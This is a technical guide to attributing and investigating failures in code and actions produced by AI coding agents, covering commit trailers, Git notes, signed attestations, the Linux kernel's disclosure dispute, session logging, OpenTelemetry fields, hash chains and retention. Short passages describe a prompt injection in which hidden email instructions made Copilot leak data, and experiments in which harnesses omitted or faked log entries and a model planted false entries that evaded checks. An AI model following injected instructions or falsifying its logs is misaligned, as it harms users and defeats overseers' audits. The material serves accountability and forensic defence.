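Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, fills in much of what Agent Trace leaves open. As Git AI's *Track AI code from prompt to production* explains, the extension registers a hook (a command that runs automatically) with each supported agent. Every time the agent edits a file or runs a shell command, the hook notes which lines changed. When someone commits, Git AI gathers those notes into one Git note, a piece of text that Git attaches to a commit without altering it. A sample looks like this:

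```
src/auth.ts
  session_1  1-8,10-21
  session_2  9,22-30
src/db.ts
  session_1  12-19
```

Two sessions contributed to the first file, and the second wrote line 9 in the middle of the first one's work. Git AI links each session to its agent and model, and each line to the tool call that produced it. This is much more useful to an investigator than a trailer because it identifies the session directly.

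Git AI's developer says the attribution survives squashing, rebasing, amending and automatic reformatting, because the extension detects each Git operation and updates the notes to match. A team should test this with its own workflow before relying on it. For example, a squash made with a button on a hosting site runs on the site's servers, where an extension on a laptop can't detect it.

The method also depends on the hook, so AI-written code looks like human work if the hook doesn't run. The hook doesn't run when a developer pastes code from a chat window into a file, because no agent has called a tool. It also doesn't run for a team member who hasn't installed the extension.

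Keeping notes outside the commit leaves the history clean but makes them weaker evidence. Someone with permission to push notes can change one later without changing the commit's hash, so a false note may be recent, whereas a false trailer was normally false from the start.

### When a person edits half of an agent's function

Suppose an agent writes this function for the shop, as lines 41 to 50 of `refunds.py`:

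```
41  def refund_due(order, days):
42      paid = order.total_cents
43      fee = order.fee_cents
44      if days > 30:
45          return 0
46      share = (30 - days) / 30
47      amount = paid * share
48      amount = amount - fee
49      amount = round(amount)
50      return amount
```

The refund shrinks over 30 days, and the shop keeps a fixed fee. The function wrongly lets the refund fall below zero. If a customer paid €30 and returns the goods after 29 days, a thirtieth of the price, or €1, is left before the fee. Subtracting a €5 fee gives minus €4, so the shop would charge the customer for sending the goods back.

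A colleague finds the names `share` and `amount` vague and renames them `fraction` and `refund_cents`. This changes each of the last five lines, half of the function, but not the arithmetic.

If the colleague does this before anyone commits, the `files` part of an Agent Trace record could look like this:

```json
"files": [{
  "path": "refunds.py",
  "conversations": [{
    "contributor": {"type": "ai",
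                    "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-5-5"},
    "ranges": [
      {"start_line": 41, "end_line": 45},
      {"start_line": 46, "end_line": 50,
       "contributor": {"type": "mixed",
                       "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-5-5"}}
    ]
  }]
}]
```

The second range repeats the model ID because its contributor overrides the conversation's, and `mixed` alone could leave a reader unsure which model took part. An investigator who looks up the subtraction on line 48 finds that a person and Opus 5.5 both worked on it. If the record also linked to the conversation, as the format allows, the investigator could see within a minute that the subtraction came from the agent.

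Now suppose the agent's version is committed first, as `a41c`, and the colleague's renaming follows as `b7d0`. The same lookup now leads to the wrong commit, because `blame` returns `b7d0` for line 48. That commit's record, if there is one, will probably have the type `human`. By Cursor's definition the type should be `mixed`, since the line is still AI output that a person edited, but the colleague's editor would have to read the older record to know that. The content hash doesn't help, because the text has changed. The investigator has to trace the line back to the commit that introduced the faulty arithmetic.

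Squashing the two commits creates a third problem. The new commit has a different hash, so the record filed under `a41c` no longer matches anything that `blame` returns. A trailer might survive the squash, but it would also attribute the colleague's edits to the agent.

Line records are also a poor guide to faults that arise from how lines work together. If the colleague had rewritten the second half on the assumption that `paid` was in euros, while the agent's first half supplied cents, each half would be correct by itself, and even a perfect record of who wrote each line would not settle whose mistake it was.

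### Signed attestations

An attestation is a statement with a digital signature, which anyone can check against the signer's public key. in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps by which people produce software, defines a common format. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format for statements about how a build service turned source code into a finished file. A shortened one, with plain names where a real statement would have web addresses, looks like this:

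```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "shop-1.8.0.tar.gz",
               "digest": {"sha256": "6b1f..."}}],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "resolvedDependencies": [{"digest": {"gitCommit": "b7d0..."}}]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "shop-build-service"}}
  }
}
```

The statement's subject is the finished file, identified by its hash. The predicate is what the signer asserts about the file, here the commit it came from and the service that built it. The build service normally writes and signs the statement. Any later change to the statement invalidates the signature, and a changed file no longer matches the hash.

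A signature establishes who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. At SLSA's strictest build level, the build service keeps its signing key away from the developers' build scripts, so a developer can't use the key to sign a false account of a build.

SLSA's build statement has no standard field for the model that wrote the code. An investigator could use it to trace the file that failed to the right commit, but would need another kind of mark to identify the model. in-toto lets people define new kinds of predicate, so a company that runs agents on its own servers could sign a statement with the model served, the harness version and a hash of the session log. The same scheme would be much weaker on a laptop, because a developer who can access the signing key can sign any statement.

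| Mark | After a squash | After a rebase | After a later human edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trailer | Survives if the new message includes it, and then covers the whole combined commit | Survives | Stays on the old commit; `blame` points to the person's commit |
| Agent's account | Usually one main author remains; the signature is lost | The author's name survives; the signature is lost | Edited lines appear under the person's name |
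| Agent Trace record | Depends on the tool that stores it | Depends on the tool; a Jujutsu change ID survives | Untouched lines keep their record; edited lines lead to the newer commit |
| Git AI note | Git AI merges it into the new commit's note | Git AI copies it to the new commit | Untouched lines keep their session |
| Attestation of a finished file | No effect on a file already built, if the team keeps the old commit | Same as for a squash | The next build needs a new attestation |

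An attestation that covers a commit rather than a finished file stops matching when the commit is squashed or rebased, so someone has to issue a new one.

### How marks go wrong

Most marks depend on settings that the user controls. Claude Code, for example, has an `attribution` setting that contains the text it adds to commits. A user can replace the text, or remove the trailer by leaving the setting empty. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as an employer's preferred format or a dislike of clutter, so a missing trailer is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

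Human-written code can also be wrongly credited to an agent. In April 2026, Microsoft's VS Code editor credited Copilot on commits by people who had disabled its AI features, and Microsoft later reversed the change. Such errors particularly distort failure counts, because they add human mistakes to a model's total. They also give anyone who wants to disown a commit from that period a plausible excuse. An investigator who finds a Copilot trailer from that month should check the VS Code version and look for a session log before relying on the trailer.

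A trailer may name the wrong model even when an agent wrote the code. If the harness fills in the model from the settings, the trailer will be wrong whenever a fallback model did the work. Some teams use the project's instruction file to ask the agent to write the trailer itself. That is worse, because models are unreliable when asked what they are, as Cai and colleagues found. The harness should copy the served model's ID from the provider's response.

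### The Linux kernel's dispute over model names

The Linux kernel developers asked contributors for the exact model version but dropped the rule within a year.

They had discussed a disclosure tag since July 2025. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after the project's infrastructure, argued then that details such as the version and prompt didn't belong in trailers. In Ryabitsev's reply to *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), he preferred to put them in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches (proposed changes).

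The policy put them in a trailer anyway. In the edition for kernel 7.0, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked for this format, with an example:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The last two words in the example are names of code analysis tools. `claude-3-opus` isn't a full model ID, since Anthropic's IDs from that period ended in a date. A contributor who followed the official example exactly would not have recorded a fixed version.

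The policy also barred agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter had to review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it.

Enforcement was weak from the start. The project's patch-checking script, *checkpatch*, at first reported an error on the new tag because it expected an email address. Levin fixed this with a patch that added the tag to the list of known tags and skipped the address test. The script could then recognise the tag, but it could not verify whether the named model had done any of the work.

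On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, proposed replacing the agent and version with "LLM" (large language model). He complained that the kernel's history had become something like free advertising for AI companies, and wrote in the patch that the detail provided "little or no useful information".

In a reply to *Simplify attribution*, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, remembered two reasons for it (Corbet, 2026). The project could find the affected commits if a copyright ruling went against a particular model, or if a model proved prone to a particular type of security flaw. He wouldn't guess whether either would ever prove useful.

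The second reason is the one that matters for tracing incidents. Mark Brown (2026), another maintainer in the same thread, recalled that the names should help reviewers assess patches, but wasn't sure that the differences between patches came from the tools, since they might come from the skill of the people using them.

Brown may well be right, but that isn't a good reason to drop the model's name, because nobody can test the claim without knowing which model version was used. Git already stores who submitted each commit. If the model version were recorded too, somebody could compare patches the same developer made with different models, which would hold skill roughly constant.

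Theodore Ts'o made the more practical objection that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026). A mandatory version field would force them to reveal a confidential name or make one up. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted only a signal for reviewers that someone had used an LLM, and suggested making up a name (quoted in Layton, 2026).

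Several developers thought the tag recorded the wrong thing. Jori Koolstra argued that what mattered was the job the LLM had done, since that might change how a reviewer approached the patch. On 22 July, Corbet's patch *coding-assistants* put Brauner's wording forward for wider agreement, and Ryabitsev replied with a way to record the job:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

Ryabitsev had found it easy to teach an agent to add these notes, and didn't ask for them to go into the current patch. They would help an investigator learn what someone had asked the model to do, which the Moonwell trailer didn't show. They wouldn't help find every commit by a faulty version. There is room for both kinds of information, and the only reason to choose between them was the objection to advertising.

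Christoph Hellwig (2026), also in *Simplify attribution*, thought a tag was no help at all. When developers change code with an automated tool such as Coccinelle, they often put the script in the commit message, which Hellwig found useful. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the prompt. It's less useful than a script, because running it again may produce different code, but an investigator would learn far more from it than from "LLM".

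By 10 August, the Linux kernel's development documentation had adopted Brauner's wording and asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM". The larger problem was that most contributors didn't follow the rule, whatever its wording. Corbet had counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of kernel 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) puts the share for kernel 7.3 at about 10% of 18,533 commits and adds that developers are believed to use AI much more widely. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. At least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them.

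Nobody could force contributors to disclose their use of LLMs, either. Vlastimil Babka, quoted by Stoakes (2026), noted that a contributor confronted about a missing tag can deny using one. Even about 1,850 tagged commits would have been a doubtful sample for comparing models, because people who follow disclosure rules may also be more careful with their code.

At a summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the tag. Kroah-Hartman now supported its removal. Laurent Pinchart objected that the project still needed clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, responded by attacking rules against AI tools, which he compared to a ban on compilers. His argument was about whether people may use AI, and it has little bearing on the subject of the patch, which was whether they should record that use.

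Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests for a set of patches that Torvalds submitted the same week. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of operations. In this case, everybody knew an agent had written the code because Torvalds had said so openly.

By 5 November the current Linux kernel documentation had no section on attribution and no mention of "Assisted-by". It still banned agents from signing off code and held the human submitter fully responsible. The page doesn't show a kernel version, and the 7.0 edition still contains the original request for an agent name and model version, so contributors can find either set of instructions online.

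Slashdot's headline is overstated, however. The Linux kernel documentation also includes *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which explains that reviewers benefit from knowing which parts of a contribution came from people and which from tools. In a July reply to *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Pinchart pointed out that these guidelines clearly ask contributors to disclose code-generation tools. The October proposal left the guidelines unchanged. The suggestion at the summit was to put the disclosure in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had wanted in 2025.

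The move to cover letters makes an investigator's work harder. A trailer stays in every copy of the code's history, where a program can count trailers in seconds, while a cover letter is free text in an email, and someone has to find the right email for each commit. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether they came from LLM code. Nobody could do that reliably under the old rule either, because nine commits in ten were untagged. Brauner's patch in the summer, not the decision in Prague, caused the loss of model versions.

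### Which mark to use

Line-level records that link to a session are the best choice for learning from a single failure, and Git AI's notes make that session easiest to find. The notes suit a company that can install the extension on every developer's machine, but they would probably fail in a project like the kernel, where contributors choose their own tools.

A trailer on every commit is enough to find a pattern across many failures, provided that the harness automatically writes the exact ID of the model served in it. The team should also keep trailers when it squashes commits, and avoid combining work from several models in one commit. Agent Trace's four categories add little for this purpose unless the tools also fill in the optional model ID.

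If the findings may be used in a dispute, trailers and unsigned notes are not enough, because the party with the most to gain could have written them. Signed attestations and the hosting service's logs are stronger evidence. Agents should also have separate accounts so that their actions don't appear under an employee's name.

A private team can combine these cheaply by having the harness put a session identifier in the trailer, alongside the model ID:

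```
Assisted-by: claude-code:claude-opus-5-5
Agent-Session: 7f3c19
```

The second line is an invented tag, not a standard one. With it, the commit message doesn't have to include effort levels, prompts and tool permissions, because the investigator can look them up under the identifier. The tag would be much less useful for a public project, since the session logs are usually on contributors' own computers and may contain private material. It is useless to anyone once the log is gone.

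## Logging what agents did and keeping the logs

The session log that an identifier such as `7f3c19` refers to should let someone who wasn't involved work out what people asked the agent to do, what it read, what it had permission to do and what it did.

### What a session log must hold

Suppose H. Koster, who works at the imaginary shop, asks an agent to delete November's test orders from the database. The agent deletes 212 orders, and 40 of them turn out to be real. A complete log would contain these events:

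| Event | Example | What it helps an investigator establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Koster asks for the deletion of November's test orders | Whether the request was wrong or vague |
| Retrieved material | Wiki page 88, version 14: test orders have customer numbers below 1000 | What the agent had to go on |
| Sub-agent | Session `8b20c4` starts session `8b20c5` to write the query | Which agent wrote the query, and on whose instructions |
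| Permissions | Account `shop-maint`, with the right to delete production data | Why nothing blocked the deletion |
| Approval | Koster approves `call_07` at 14:31:02, with the full query on screen | What Koster agreed to |
| Tool call | `call_07`: delete November orders with customer numbers below 1000 | The exact action |
| Result | The database removes 212 rows | The extent of the damage |
| Output | A message to Koster that 212 test orders are gone | Whether the agent's account matched the result |

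The shop had started giving low customer numbers to real customers, but nobody had updated the wiki. A log that recorded only tool calls would make this look like the model's mistake. The log also needs the text of the page as the agent read it, or a version number that leads to that text, because somebody will probably correct the wiki soon after the incident. An investigator who then opened the page would find the right rule and might conclude that the agent had ignored it.

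The approval entry should include what Koster saw. If the screen showed only "Delete test orders?", Koster approved something much vaguer than the query.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and works out the evidence investigators would need to identify each one. System factors include training data, the system prompt and faults in the harness. Contextual factors include an unclear task or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and the term doesn't imply that agents think as people do. The paper sorts the evidence into three categories and separates what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

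| Category | Put in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the harness's components, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and component documents, change logs, secure access to the same version |
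| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, possible actions and access requirements | Attempted actions, responses, errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after |

Retrieved pages and tool details mostly help identify contextual factors, while system prompts and harness logs help identify system factors. For cognitive errors, the useful parts of the activity log are the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps.

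Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but omit the information needed to explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have misclassified the hidden text as a user's request, or identified the text as suspect and followed it anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning to determine which happened.

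Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to extend this kind of list to attacks on agents. Much of what they add is useful for accidents too:

- **Memory.** Some agents save notes for later sessions. If an attacker plants a false note in March and it does harm in June, June's log shows only that the agent read it. A record of every write leads back to March.
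- **Delegation and identity.** The log should trace a task back to the person or agent that started it, and name the identity behind each tool call. Otherwise an investigator who finds the query in `8b20c5` might think that a person had asked for it directly.
- **Autonomy.** A system may require approval for every deletion by design, while a user has switched the approval prompts off. The log needs both the intended and the actual level of autonomy.
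- **Communication between agents.** Each agent can work as expected while the combination fails, so the log needs their messages, the protocols they used and the limits on which components trust each other.

These additions come from expert judgement. Pustozerova and colleagues didn't test whether the extra fields help investigators find causes more often, and they leave open which fields should be mandatory. Their list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used. Anyone who reads a valid token in a log gains the agent's access, so logging the token's serial number or hash is safer.

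### Joining the records

The log also needs identifiers that appear in other systems' records. In the earlier refund example, the agent wrote its faulty function in session `7f3c19` and committed it as `a41c`. Suppose the shop released that commit as it was. Five records then cover the path from the session to the failure:

| Record | Written by | Identifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session log | Harness | Session `7f3c19`, tool call `call_12`, commit `a41c` |
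| Commit | Git | `a41c`, with `7f3c19` in a trailer |
| Build attestation | Build service | `a41c`, hash of the finished file |
| Deployment log | Deployment service | Hash of the finished file, deployment `d-208` |
| Production error log | Shop's server | `d-208`, the customer's order number |

Each record shares an identifier with the next. Someone has to set this up in advance, for example by configuring the server to add its deployment number to every error. Matching records by time works poorly, because clocks on different machines differ and several agents may be working at once.

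When an agent acts directly, the harness has to send an identifier with the action, and the system receiving the action has to save it. The shop's harness could put `call_07` in a comment inside the database query. If the database logs full queries, its log will then show which tool call the query came from.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the permission must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent keeps a log, a separate authorisation server records permissions, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

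For email `tx-19`, the server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and hash match in all three logs, so this email met the policy.

The agent's log for `tx-23` contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the server's log shows no permission that covers the email. If that log is complete, the email broke the policy, whatever the user meant by clicking. Koster's approval has the same weakness if only the agent's harness recorded it.

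Email `tx-31` has no shared identifier, and the server's log for that hour is lost. Zhao leaves this case undecided because the permission may have existed.

### OpenTelemetry's fields

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that programs produce for monitoring. Its basic unit is a span, a record of one operation. Each span has an identifier and can point to the span that started it, so a set of linked spans, called a trace, can show which agent started which. OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions set common names for the fields in these spans. The fields below come from two of its documents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

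| Part of the session | Field | When tools should record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | When available |
| Agent's version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | When available |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | When available |
| Model served | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Provider's identifier for the response | `gen_ai.response.id` | Recommended |
| System prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Only if the user opts in |
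| Messages to and from the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Only if the user opts in |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Only if the user opts in |
| Tool and tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended |
| Tool call's arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the user opts in |
| Approval, or the account used | No dedicated field on the agent and tool spans | Left to the developer |

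With the default settings, the shop's trace would show that an agent called a database tool, but not the query, the wiki page or the number of rows. That is enough to monitor speed and errors, but nearly useless for this investigation. Opting in to recording retrieved documents might not help much either, because the format specifies only each document's identifier and relevance score. The shop would have to add the wiki page's version number itself.

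The defaults exist because prompts and outputs are often long and sensitive, and the people who need to monitor a service shouldn't necessarily read its users' messages. For production systems with these problems, OpenTelemetry recommends saving the text in separate storage, with its own access controls, and putting a reference in the span. Teams should also check whether their monitoring system uses sampling, which means keeping only some traces to save money, because it may drop the one an investigator needs.

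The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they had "Development" status and no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's main site, confirms that the project no longer maintains the conventions there, so developers should check the field names above against the new repository.

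Field names have already changed. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including one that replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Older tools are supposed to keep producing the old names until a user opts in to the new ones. Two teams in one company can therefore store the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss the other team's records. Saving the version of the conventions with each log helps avoid this.

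Other standards may fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, reached the final-draft stage in August. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force covers agents' identities and permissions. Zhao notes that the draft's minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

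A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. Each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Numbering the entries, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) does, makes gaps easier to find.

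Three entries from Koster's session could look like this, with short invented hashes in place of the real 64-character ones:

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Koster approves `call_07` | `GENESIS` | `3fa1` |
| 2 | `call_07`: delete November orders with customer numbers below 1000 | `3fa1` | `90c7` |
| 3 | The database removes 212 rows | `90c7` | `d25e` |

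Suppose someone later changes 1000 to 100 in entry 2, to make the query look more careful.

1. A checking program recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets `b118`, which doesn't match the stored `90c7`.
2. The culprit replaces `90c7` with `b118` in entry 2. Entry 3 still has `90c7` as its previous hash, so the check fails there.
3. The culprit recalculates entry 3 as well, which gives `47ae`. All three entries now match one another, and the check passes.

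The last step is detectable only if somebody had saved `d25e` where the culprit couldn't change it. *aiAuthZ* makes the latest hash available so that a company can save it in a public log or in storage that blocks overwriting. A saved hash protects only earlier entries, so a company that saves one a day leaves up to a day's entries open to undetected rewriting.

Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain, because entry 3 does not follow from entry 1. Deleting entry 3 leaves a valid chain of two entries, so again only the saved `d25e` would reveal the loss.

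A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness logged every event. If Koster never approved anything and the harness wrote entry 1 anyway, `3fa1` is the correct hash of a false statement. If the agent ran a second deletion that the harness never logged, the entries would still run from 1 to 3 without a gap. Saving `d25e` elsewhere wouldn't reveal either problem.

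In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and record a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

### Keeping the log outside the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit or delete a log stored there, and an attacker who takes control of the agent has a reason to make it do so. One precaution is to send each entry straight to another machine through an account that can add entries but not change them.

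This protects entries after they leave the harness, but the harness can still omit or misstate something. Dai and colleagues found such omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, without tampering with it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, though they looked as orderly as the rest. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

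Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and gave both versions to readers. By majority vote, groups of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

Zhao gives a short proof that no reader can verify every claim about an agent from its log alone. Suppose a firm claims that its agent sent no email without permission, and the agent's log contains two emails, both with permission. The log would be the same if the agent had also sent a third email without permission and left it out, so reading the log can't confirm the firm's claim.

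Confirming the claim requires an independent record that would show every email, such as the log of a gateway that the agent can't bypass. Disproving it is easier, because one email in a gateway's log is enough if it clearly came from the agent and a complete permissions log has no match for it.

Dai and colleagues built two records of coding agents' activity that the harness couldn't write to. A program between the harness and the model saved every request and reply, while another recorded the processes that ran and the files that changed. Comparing these records with the harness's own log exposed omissions and fabricated entries in the log.

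Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or altered text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a separate experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the false result entered the record of model traffic as well. The process record still revealed the change in all 11 cases because it held the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure.

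The method has gaps. The process record contained exit codes but not program output, so a change to the final tool result, which is never sent back to the model, could go undetected. When a model with access to the rules tried to add false entries, the original check missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from the log. A one-line fix stopped this in the next round. The tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

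Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. An AI model did most of the examination by reading the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts.

A log stored away from the agent can still be run by the same company, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that whoever runs it must then be trusted. This is a serious problem in a dispute with a customer, but it matters little when a team wants to learn from its own mistake. One possible check is to compare the log with the model provider's copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the independent record exactly.

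### Privacy, storage and retention

A full log is a risk because it can contain passwords and customers' details that users paste into prompts, as well as the contents of private files that agents read. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force a company to disclose confidential material in its report. Keeping the evidence separate from the published report reduces that risk, but the full log still needs protection.

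Storage costs can grow quickly, because a harness typically sends the conversation so far with every request. If each of 100 requests adds 1,000 tokens, the total is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

although only 100,000 of them are new. A harness can save each message once and store a list of message hashes for every request. The list also shows what the harness left out, so it could have exposed the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in spring 2026.

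Logs are often kept too briefly to help when code fails months later. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Pustozerova and colleagues note that even the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider normally stores nothing. These agreements protect confidential work, but they leave investigators without a provider's copy to check the customer's log against. A customer with such an agreement therefore needs a more complete log of its own.

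The customer's log will still lack some of the model's reasoning if the provider shows only a summary. The customer can save the summary, the number of reasoning tokens and the response identifier. The identifier may help the provider find the full reasoning, but only if the provider kept it. Even full reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so an investigator should check it against the tool calls.

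Companies can reduce these costs in several ways, each of which takes something away from a later investigation:

| Choice | What it protects | What an investigator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redact text before saving it | Secrets and names stay out of the log | The exact input, and with it an exact replay |
| Restrict access to the full text | Few people can read sensitive material | Time, and easy checking by outsiders |
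| Keep only hashes | The log holds almost no readable text | The content, unless someone else has a copy |
| Erase old text but keep the chain | Old private material becomes unreadable | The content, but not the fact or outcome of each decision |
| Keep logs longer only for high-risk work | Less data stays in storage | Details of sessions that seemed harmless |

Redaction removes less useful information if the program replaces each secret with a consistent label. If "SECRET_1" appears in both a configuration file and a deletion command, an investigator can see, without learning the password, that the agent found it in that file and used it in the command.

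*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes keeping sensitive records private and publishing only their hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Auditors can then check whether a record has changed. But a hash doesn't hide text that is easy to guess. Anyone with a list of the shop's customers could hash every email address and look for a match.

*aiAuthZ* can erase text without breaking the chain. It calculates each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the content, and stores the content separately, encrypted. When the retention period ends, the program clears the encrypted content so that nobody can recover the prompt, and adds an entry recording the erasure.

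Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, extending it when an investigation needs more time, and starting with a longer period for riskier work, such as financial decisions or access to accounts that can make purchases. The shop could keep full text for 90 days, or for two years if the agent had permission to change production data. It could keep identifiers, model IDs and hashes for as long as the resulting code stays in use, and stop all deletion as soon as someone reports an incident.

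Under this plan, the shop would keep the log of Koster's session for two years because the agent could delete orders. It might keep the log of the session that produced the refund function for only 90 days, since that agent just edited a file. If the first customer complained after five months, the shop could still find out which model wrote the function, but not what anyone had asked it to write.

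## Tracing a failure back to the session that produced it

An investigation starts from the harm and follows the chain of records backwards. In the following invented case, set at the shop from the earlier examples, neither agent writes a line that is wrong by itself.

The shop sends each refund to a payment provider, which either completes it within 20 seconds or cancels it. In June an agent wrote retry code that sends a refund once more if the provider doesn't reply within the timeout. The timeout was 30 seconds, so no reply meant the provider had cancelled the refund and a second attempt was safe. In September a second agent cut the timeout to 5 seconds because the refund page kept freezing. This would have been safe before the retry code, when the shop marked late refunds as pending and checked them overnight. H. Koster approved both changes.

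On Saturday 28 November the provider was busy and took about 8 seconds per refund. The shop gave up waiting after 5 seconds, sent each refund again, and paid 63 customers twice.

| Date, 2026 | Commit | Change | Session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | `c310` | Retry code | `2d90e1` |
| 2 September | `d482` | Timeout cut from 30 to 5 seconds, in a settings file | `5be7a4` |
| 6 October | `e05f` | Automatic reformatting of the refund code | None |
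| 30 November | `f7b9` | Fix: both attempts carry the same reference number, so the provider ignores the repeat | None |

### Preserving the evidence

The first step is to stop anything that deletes or changes records. The shop keeps the text of file-editing sessions for only 90 days, so the June session's text is already gone, and the September session's will be deleted on 1 December, three days after the incident. Retention periods on developers' own computers can be shorter. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, reports losing some transcripts of a project written by Claude because nobody had noticed that they were deleted after 30 days by default.

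Before anyone repairs the settings, the investigator should also copy them, including the deployed version, the timeout, the harness's settings file and the project's instruction file. Copying takes seconds, so it will barely delay the shop, which will rightly want to restore the 30-second timeout within minutes. The team should turn off the harness's automatic updates too, because a new version can rewrite the saved model name.

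Reopening the old session to ask the agent what happened is a bad idea at this stage. It adds entries to the log, and the session may resume on a newer model than the one that did the work.

### Locating the faulty behaviour

Duplicate refunds could come from a customer's double click, a fault at the provider, or the shop's own code. To find out which, the investigator compares the shop's log with the provider's. Each of the 63 orders appears twice, and the second request always follows the first by 5 seconds. The timeout is also 5 seconds, so the retry code probably sent the second request. The investigator uses the deployment number in the shop's log to find the code that was running on Saturday, which may not be the newest version.

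The investigator then writes a small test in which a stand-in for the provider waits 8 seconds before it replies. The test fails if the shop sends two refunds. This checks the explanation and also lets the investigator search the history for the change.

### Finding the change

The quickest method is `git blame`. On the retry code it returns `e05f`, the reformatting commit, because that was the last commit to change those lines. If Git is set to ignore spacing changes, or to skip commits on a list the team keeps, it returns `c310` instead. But `git blame` only helps with lines that somebody already suspects. Nothing in the refund code would lead an investigator to `d482`, because the timeout is in another file.

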